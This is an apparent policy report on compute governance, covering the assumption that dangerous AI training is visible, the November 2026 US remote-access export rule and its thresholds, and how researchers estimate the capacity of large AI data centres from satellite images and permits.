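# Frontier Concentration, the Spread of Trailing AI Capability, and the Visibility of Computing Power

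## What the rules assume about computing power

Compute governance uses rules about computing hardware to observe or control the development of artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. The two most important kinds of rule are know-your-customer (KYC) rules and cluster reporting. KYC rules require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, and sometimes whoever owns or backs those customers. Cluster reporting requires anyone who owns or operates a large group of AI chips to report it to a government. Both assume that anyone who builds dangerous AI will need a lot of hardware, and that a government can find that hardware and trace it to someone.

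Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave this idea its present form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to notice what compute might mean for governance, but they developed the full argument. That argument depends on a few facts about how developers make AI models and how people use them.

### Making a model and running one

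A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of operations in a training run measures its size. This is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used both measures. According to Sastry and colleagues, it set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The largest runs probably passed that level in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's estimate as relayed in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report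 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers called parameters or "weights", which determine what the model produces from a given input. Developers find good values for the weights by training the network. They feed it examples, and an algorithm compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples. That stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once.

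Developers use so many chips mostly to save time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b, a fairly modest model, took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. A single H100 would take about 240 years to do this. A thousand would take three months and ten thousand would take nine days, ignoring the time lost to coordination. Coordination takes time because chips working on the same run have to keep exchanging results, so developers usually put them close together in one large data centre with very fast internal connections.

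Inference, the running of a finished model, needs much less hardware than training because the weights no longer change, and the computer only has to hold them in memory and pass one input through them. OpenAI compressed most of the roughly 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b to 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to about 61 gigabytes, so the model fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with 16 gigabytes. Bigger models also need far less hardware to run than to train. The French company Mistral trained a 675-billion-parameter model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to the model card for *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. One server with eight H200s can run it, according to vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide*.

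Someone with a single machine can run a copy of the model, but not at anything like the volume a large company can. Answering questions from millions of people takes thousands of chips, and Sastry and colleagues report that inference already took up most AI compute when they wrote. "Reasoning" systems need even more because they work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

A model's developer decides whether outsiders can have a copy. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the weights, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can't revoke access or add further safeguards after releasing such a model, and that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals.

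The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes frontier models as the most capable ones available at a given time. For safety purposes, the frontier must also include models that only their developers can use so far. Sastry and colleagues point out that some risks could arise from a model that a company runs only internally.

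### Why compute looked governable

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue, for four reasons, that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control.

Compute is detectable because it requires large facilities. The AI supercomputers of early 2024 contained tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts, and occupied buildings as large as several football fields, which needed cooling equipment, power connections and permits. Compute is also excludable, because using a chip requires owning or renting it, and whoever holds the chip can cut the user off. Published data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

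Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connection bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. The supply chain for chips is also concentrated, so a government that wants to know where they went has few companies to ask. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

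Most of this argument concerns how models are made rather than how they are used. Sastry and colleagues rate the finished model itself low on detectability and quantifiability. They expected regulators to find it extremely difficult to locate every computer running a given model, because a copy needs so little hardware. They give this as a reason for supervising development, since they expected training to be visible.

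### The assumption in four links

KYC rules and cluster reporting rest on the premise that a government can find any computing power large enough to produce dangerous AI and tie it to a responsible party. This premise can be called the compute-visibility assumption. It separates fairly naturally into four claims, though Sastry and colleagues don't lay it out as a chain.

1. Dangerous capability needs much compute.
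2. That compute sits in few places.
3. Governments can find those places.
4. Someone can identify the people using them.

Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the other three were true. For example, a dangerous model might not need much compute. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance on that task with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, but the worry is that a similarly small, specialised model could be used to design pathogens. Its developer could train it in a well-known data centre, under a real name, and attract no attention because the job was too small to check. The 2023 executive order made some allowance for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

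Even if danger does require a very large training run, a developer could split the run across a dozen data centres. Every site might be known and every customer record accurate, yet no single site would be big enough to report. Sastry and colleagues thought better methods for training with less communication between chips might make such splitting practical, though they expected it to remain enormously expensive.

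A state could also try to conceal a single large cluster by putting it underground, or inside a factory that uses a lot of power for other purposes. Underground data centres exist, but in early 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of none that housed an AI supercomputer. They thought hiding a site would probably make it much more expensive.

A government can know where a data centre is without knowing who is using it. Much of the industry rents its chips over the internet, so the building's owner, the customer and the customer's parent company may be in three different countries. A Chinese company that can't import advanced US chips might rent time on the same chips in a third country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access in November 2026 to close this route (BIS, 2026).

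Cluster reporting and know-your-customer (KYC) rules both depend heavily on the claim that dangerous capability needs a lot of compute, but they don't depend equally on the other assumptions. Cluster reporting requires clusters that a government can find, because otherwise the government has only the owner's word. A KYC rule needs less outside detection, because the provider knows where its own machines are, but it does little if customers can hide behind intermediaries.

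That claim is also the least clear of the four, because "needs" could refer to making the capability or to using it. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, but anyone with one suitable GPU can now run it. OpenAI tested whether attackers could retrain the model into a serious biological or cyber threat and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" threshold, so this example illustrates only the hardware gap. But the same gap would exist for a more dangerous open-weight model, which later users could run without the visible cluster needed to make it.

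### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

Every policy rests on assumptions, most of which don't deserve much worry. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for picking out the ones that do. They developed it at the research institute RAND for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating trends into a single likely future. They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans, and consider it important if its negation would significantly change those plans. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in his later book of the same name.

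An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it within the period the plan covers, regardless of how much the plan depends on it. Dewar gives the example of planning dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan always depends on your companion being free that evening, so that assumption is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but probably safe if it is for your spouse's birthday. The assumptions to watch are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

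A signpost is an event or threshold showing that a vulnerable assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. For the dinner, a forecast of evening rain would be one. Once planners know what to watch for, they can take shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true, such as getting an unreliable car repaired before the dinner. They can also take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

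The compute-visibility assumption meets the test for a load-bearing assumption. If a laptop were enough to *make* a dangerous model, a government could not fix its KYC rule by lowering the threshold at which cloud companies check their customers, and would need a different kind of policy. Signposts are harder to choose. A frontier-sized training run spread over many small sites would clearly be a signpost for the claim that compute sits in few places. But Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and not the product of deliberate deception, and a developer evading a reporting rule would keep such a run quiet, so not having seen one is only weak evidence that none has happened.

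How vulnerable the assumption is depends on two trends that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. Their figures suggest why frontier development now relies on very large sites. The compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months, but the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by spending more on bigger clusters.

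The most advanced training is moving into a few gigawatt-scale sites, which are about as hard to hide as a power station. Trailing capability, meaning what models behind the frontier can do, spreads through downloadable weights and cheap hardware. It follows the frontier after a lag, which is the time cheaper or open models take to match a level the frontier has reached. Under the rules, frontier training is becoming easier to detect, while the computing behind trailing capability is becoming harder to detect. It is not yet clear which of the two kinds of computing dangerous capabilities will need.

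## What customer-identification and reporting rules require now

Rules on compute can cover the customers who rent it, the clusters that supply it, the models trained on it, or the chips that cross borders. US governments have tried all of these since 2021, but most of the attempts lapsed or remained proposals. At the end of 2026, the binding federal rules are about chip exports, and chip sellers and foreign data centres must do some customer checks to comply with them. No federal rule appears to require owners of large clusters to report them.

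The export rules measure a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over a group of chips.

| Rule | What it covers | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | None | Stands, but binds no cloud company by itself |
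| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models and clusters | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models); 10^20 operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| Cloud rule (January 2024) | Foreign customers and their large training runs | Commerce Department to set | Proposal only |
| Reporting rule (September 2024) | Models and clusters | 10^26 operations; 10^20 operations per second | Proposal only |
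| Export guidance (May 2025) | Chip exports | Extra scrutiny above 10 megawatts | Advice on existing law |
| Chip-export rule (January 2026) | Chip sales to China | Under 21,000 TPP per chip | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | Left to regulators | Passed the House only |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip exports, with customer checks | 12 million aggregate TPP | In force |
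| EU AI Act | Models | 10^25 operations | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Models | 10^26 operations | In force |

### The rules before November 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could find out who had paid. The order directed the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records.

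Commerce published its proposal three years later. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address and means of payment, and find out who ultimately owned the account. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's dealings with them could result in the training of a "large AI model" with potential uses in cyber attacks. Such a model had to meet technical conditions, which Commerce would publish and revise as the field changed, and be able to help with or automate attacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set interim technical conditions of 10^26 training operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule.

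The 2023 order also called for developers to report on training, security and safety tests, and for cluster owners to report the location and total computing power of each site, whether or not their customers were foreign. In September 2024 BIS, the department's export-control bureau, proposed requiring these reports quarterly, so that the government would know what the most capable systems could do and how well their owners protected them. The proposal would also have raised the networking speed above which a cluster had to be reported, from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction behind the proposal, and BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule.

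Policy then moved almost entirely to exports. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and issued guidance meant to keep chips sold abroad from being used to train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. That guidance advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In further guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a licence, because that requirement predated the abandoned rule.

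The chip-export rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) was meant to allow some sales to China on conditions. It covers chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 TPP, falls under the first limit, while the newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. Sales to China can't exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. This screening requirement applied to licensed buyers in China, but Chinese companies were also renting chips elsewhere.

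### Who needs a licence under the remote-access rule

As the US tightened its limits on chip sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips. National Law Review attributes this largely to data centres built to rent computing power to Chinese customers, and partly to smuggling.

The stated aim of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to prevent such rentals from helping "certain foreign actors" threaten US national security, for example by developing weapons or running cyber-espionage. (The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because a presidential order requires the term.) It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

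The rule adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. It applies to anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. That group consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

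A data centre may need a licence after it has bought its chips. If one in Malaysia buys chips to serve European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement covers operators that had no part in importing the hardware and makes no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer about later changes of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

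Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent a large number of H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The January 2024 proposal would have covered this case, because it applied to foreign customers of US cloud companies.

### Linked sites, hidden owners and missing answers

The threshold measures how much computing power goes to covered companies, regardless of the site's size. A site with 100,000 chips can stay below it by renting only a few hundred to Chinese customers. An operator can't avoid it simply by dividing those customers among several of its sites, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", for which a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities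 networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.

This partly addresses the problem of developers splitting a training run across many places, but the limit applies to data centres rather than to a customer's total use. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would apparently cross no threshold if it ran ten separate jobs. If it joined them into one training run, the sites might count as linked, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips and might have no reason to suspect that other sites were involved.

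Customers can also hide behind other companies. Under the rule, a chip seller is therefore expected to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether any customer is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of someone in a covered country. BIS says that this should stop companies from escaping through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that asking about control as well as ownership is a broad reading of who the "ultimate parent" is. It also reports that the rule covers some customers with no Chinese owner, if they use the computing power to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. To comply, a data centre therefore needs to know something about its customers' customers.

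In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule goes further. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know that the hardware is headed for a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. Data centres that would rather not ask who their customers are may therefore find it hard to buy more chips, though this would matter less to one that already has all the chips it needs. The seller must keep the customer information and be able to give it to BIS, but doesn't have to file it.

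The main exemption covers computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. BIS says these systems don't pose the same security threat. Companies relying on the exemption must file a report. According to WilmerHale, the definition of a recommender system excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The exemption therefore depends on what the customer runs, which is harder to establish than the customer's identity.

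Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of compute to covered companies before publication have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". By ordinary counting, that period ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

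A companion measure now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling there. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, but the rule's own summary names only the five.) Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must give the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to work out roughly how many chips a US company has accumulated in those countries, which makes them the nearest thing to cluster reporting now in force. However, they cover only shipments, so they don't show whether the chips later form a single cluster.

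### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that figure, in trillions, by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,832, so 758 H100s just exceed the threshold of 12 million. National Law Review puts the count for Nvidia's newer B300 chips at 223, or four of the company's 72-chip racks.

TPP is a rate, whereas the EU and California thresholds count the total operations used to train a model. Comparing them requires assumptions about how long the chips run and how much of their advertised speed they achieve. At 40 per cent of full speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, 758 H100s perform about 3.0 x 10^17 operations per second, or about 2.3 x 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 x 10^24 in a year.

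These figures assume 16-bit training. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, but its TPP stays the same because each operation counts for half as much. Thresholds based on a total number of operations are not adjusted for precision. At 8-bit precision, the same 758 chips could perform up to 1.9 x 10^25 operations in a year if they still reached 40 per cent of their top speed. Real training runs often mix precisions, so their totals would fall between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures.

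| Training total | Used in | 758 H100s, 16-bit | 758 H100s, 8-bit | H100s needed to finish in 90 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Biological threshold of the revoked 2023 order | 4 days | 2 days | 33 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 13 months | 6 months | 3,250 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 32,500 |

The EU and California laws regulate developers and do not require cloud companies to identify their customers. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations. To provide transparency about catastrophic risks, it requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the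 state. The largest developers must also publish their safety plans.

A Chinese company renting just under the November limit could reach the EU's threshold in about a year, but would need a decade to reach California's. It could train a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million H100-hours, in about 115 days on 758 H100s. It could also train small specialised models like AlphaFold 2. Mistral's 3,000 H200s would be about four times the limit.

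The cluster threshold proposed in September 2024, 10^20 operations per second, was far higher. Reaching it at 16-bit precision requires about 101,000 H100s, or 133 times as much hardware as the November limit. Counting 8-bit operations instead lowers the number to about 50,500. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was much closer to the new limit. It would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

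Assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 for the chip, its server and cooling, 758 of them draw roughly one megawatt, while the 2024 cluster would have drawn about 140. A government might notice the larger site from its power connection. A one-megawatt share of somebody else's data centre can't be distinguished on a satellite image, so the November rule has to rely on sales records and customer checks. The rule therefore depends heavily on the compute-visibility assumption's claim that someone can identify the user, and only a little on its claim that governments can find the hardware.

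The low limit applies only to customers tied to the listed countries, so it is not a broad safety rule. A British company with no such ties could rent 100,000 chips in Norway to train the most capable model in the world without needing a licence under section 744.24. The revoked reporting rules instead covered very large clusters and training runs, whoever owned them, because the government wanted to know what the models could do.

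### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer in Malaysia to someone in Shanghai doesn't obviously involve any of these, because the machine stays where it is. US export law did not generally prohibit data centres from selling such access before the new rule, according to the law firm Freshfields. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology". Cloud companies had based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

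The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, license and punish. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that BIS needs the Act to secure its authority over cloud computing. It also warns that the House text might extend beyond chips and give BIS control over foreign access to US AI models. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

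BIS went ahead without the bill. It argues that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as an in-country transfer. This has some basis, because the export regulations already define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. But WilmerHale reads BIS's earlier support for the bill as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new statute, and considers BIS's authority for parts of the rule unclear. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

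Some parts of the rule are more open to legal challenge than others. Requiring a licence to ship a chip because of what the buyer plans to do with it is an ordinary export control, and the customer checks mostly support that requirement. The claim that a data centre also needs a licence when it takes on a new customer for chips it already owns is doubtful. If a court struck down only this second requirement, BIS could still refuse future shipments to the data centre, but it would have much less control over the chips already there.

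BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. A control it issued in October 2023 requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in a covered country. BIS now says that this always included exports where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's computing power. Because the test depends on share rather than amount, a data centre with 100 chips that rented 60 to a Chinese company could be in violation while far below 12 million TPP. BIS advises companies that breached the control to disclose it voluntarily. National Law Review treats this interpretation as a retroactive ban on a business that had seemed lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. The dispute could affect how much BIS learns about existing users, because an operator that discloses its Chinese customers to get a licence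 may also be giving BIS evidence of a past violation.

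## The case that a concentrating frontier is easier to see

The remote-access rule of November 2026 regulates as little as one megawatt of computing power, an amount nobody can identify from outside a building. The largest AI site is more than a thousand times that size. Some people who work on compute governance find hope in this difference because they expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the most capable models, and they think developers can train those models only at sites too large to hide.

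The argument starts from the premise that developers need ever bigger clusters to stay at the frontier. A site with several hundred thousand chips costs tens of billions of dollars, which few companies can raise, and draws as much power as a city, which is hard to arrange in secret. A government could therefore make a short list of the places where new capabilities are likely to appear. It would need to find every site big enough for a frontier training run, but not every AI chip. It would also have some warning, because these sites take more than a year to build.

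### How quickly the largest sites have grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. It includes systems that stood on one campus and, when they opened, had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from better ones. Their power needs and hardware costs each doubled roughly every year. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

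Companies owned 40 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of it and China 15 per cent. But the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so these shares are accurate only if the missing systems resemble the included ones, as its compilers think they broadly do. Coverage was better for the systems that matter most to this argument, those used for the 25 largest known training runs, but the dataset still included only about half of them.

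Epoch AI, a research institute where several of these authors work, now also looks for large sites in satellite images. Its database covered an estimated 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 and 46 per cent on 3 December, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true December figure could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is probably in older or smaller data centres, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 or that will draw less than about 100 megawatts when finished. Epoch also says it may have missed a large site outside the United States.

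Epoch AI finds that 99 sites hold nearly half the world's AI compute, and that the five with the most power capacity account for 28 per cent of the 99 sites' total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that the "vast majority" of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. It cites Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI, but neither dataset covers enough of the world to establish this.

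The table shows these five as Epoch ranked them in late November 2026. "IT power" is the maximum power the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
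| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes quickly, but their owners change much less. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI dominate the list of record holders. The growth rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten past observations. When Epoch varied its estimates at random to allow for errors, the record grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year, around a central figure of 3.3.

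### Stargate and the money behind the sites

The best-known of these building programmes is Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Its announced goal is 10 gigawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reported in April 2026 that there was activity at seven US sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, about as much as New York City uses at its peak. The planned figures below are for total power, including cooling, so they exceed the sites' IT power.

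| Stargate site | Planned total power (gigawatts) | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 824 megawatts of IT power operating (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Nothing operating (July); first building expected August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Nothing operating (June); completion expected late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Nothing operating (July) |
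| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Nothing operating (April) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Nothing operating (April) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Nothing operating (April) |

Abilene, the only site known to be running, accounts for about an eighth of the planned power. Even its power figure is partly an estimate. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the last two opened around 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took.

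Only a few companies are paying for most of this. Combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Not all of it was for AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their first-quarter spending of $156.1 billion was within 1 per cent of Epoch's February projection.

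### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

To find a site, Epoch's researchers follow news, company announcements and social media, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there and confirmed the buildings by comparing them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. A warehouse can look much like a data centre from above, so the researchers check for a combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

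Epoch then looks for the air-quality permit that a US data centre normally needs for its diesel backup generators. From the permit documents, it can learn how many generators the site has and how powerful each one is. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' total capacity is a reasonable first estimate of the site's power. This works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup than they would need to do that.

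The cooling equipment provides another estimate, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, measures the fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat each unit can remove. Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so it divides by an allowance for these, the "cooling overhead":

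IT power = (capacity per cooling unit x number of units) / cooling overhead

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts under standard industry conversions.

Epoch calculates the site's total power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others. It dates each stage of construction by comparing images taken months apart. It judged that the first building at Abilene was finished, partly because cars were parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second.

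Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 megawatts, that is a range of about 700 to 1,400. The cooling model was more accurate in tests, giving between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values, but Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

Epoch AI has also made larger mistakes. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin after mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another, and recognised that this was unrealistic for the building's size. In April 2026 it lowered its figure for Meta's finished Prometheus site from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million, because an industry expert said that some of the buildings were not for AI. That month it reported that 0.6 gigawatts were operating at Abilene, then halved the figure after a post by Oracle, according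 to its *Changelog*.

The research firm Cleanview also uses permits and satellite images, and its account of Abilene differs from Epoch's mainly on timing. Epoch estimates that the third and fourth buildings were running by 23 May 2026, while Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a press release from Crusoe, the site's developer, as showing that they were still offline in June. Errors like these would matter if a legal duty depended on a site's exact size or opening date, but they matter much less for a list of places to watch, because both observers had found Abilene and roughly agreed on what was there.

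Permits can also reveal a site early. Cleanview reports that Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant at Abilene five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate. Developers who generate their own power don't need to wait for a grid connection, but they need turbines, gas pipelines and air permits, and opponents can contest these in public. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for the Doña Ana County site in March 2026.

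Some large buildings are still hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Permits are also less useful abroad, where many governments don't publish them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* still puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, based partly on satellite images and company disclosures. But a government that wanted to hide a site would presumably disclose nothing, and might put the cooling equipment where satellites can't see it. Most of the sites Epoch has found belong to companies that weren't trying to hide them, so its record is little evidence of how well it could find and assess hidden ones. Epoch also can't always tell who is using a site.

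### From megawatts to chips

Crusoe disclosed that each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power and 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which shows how power converts into computing capacity.

1. Dividing 103 megawatts by 50,000 gives 2,060 watts per chip. At Epoch's usual ratio, about 1,180 of those watts go to the chip itself and the rest to its share of other processors, memory and networking.
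2. An H100 can perform 1.979 x 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Epoch's figures imply that each of these newer chips can do about 2.54 times as many.
3. The building therefore has 50,000 x 2.54, or 127,000, H100-equivalents.
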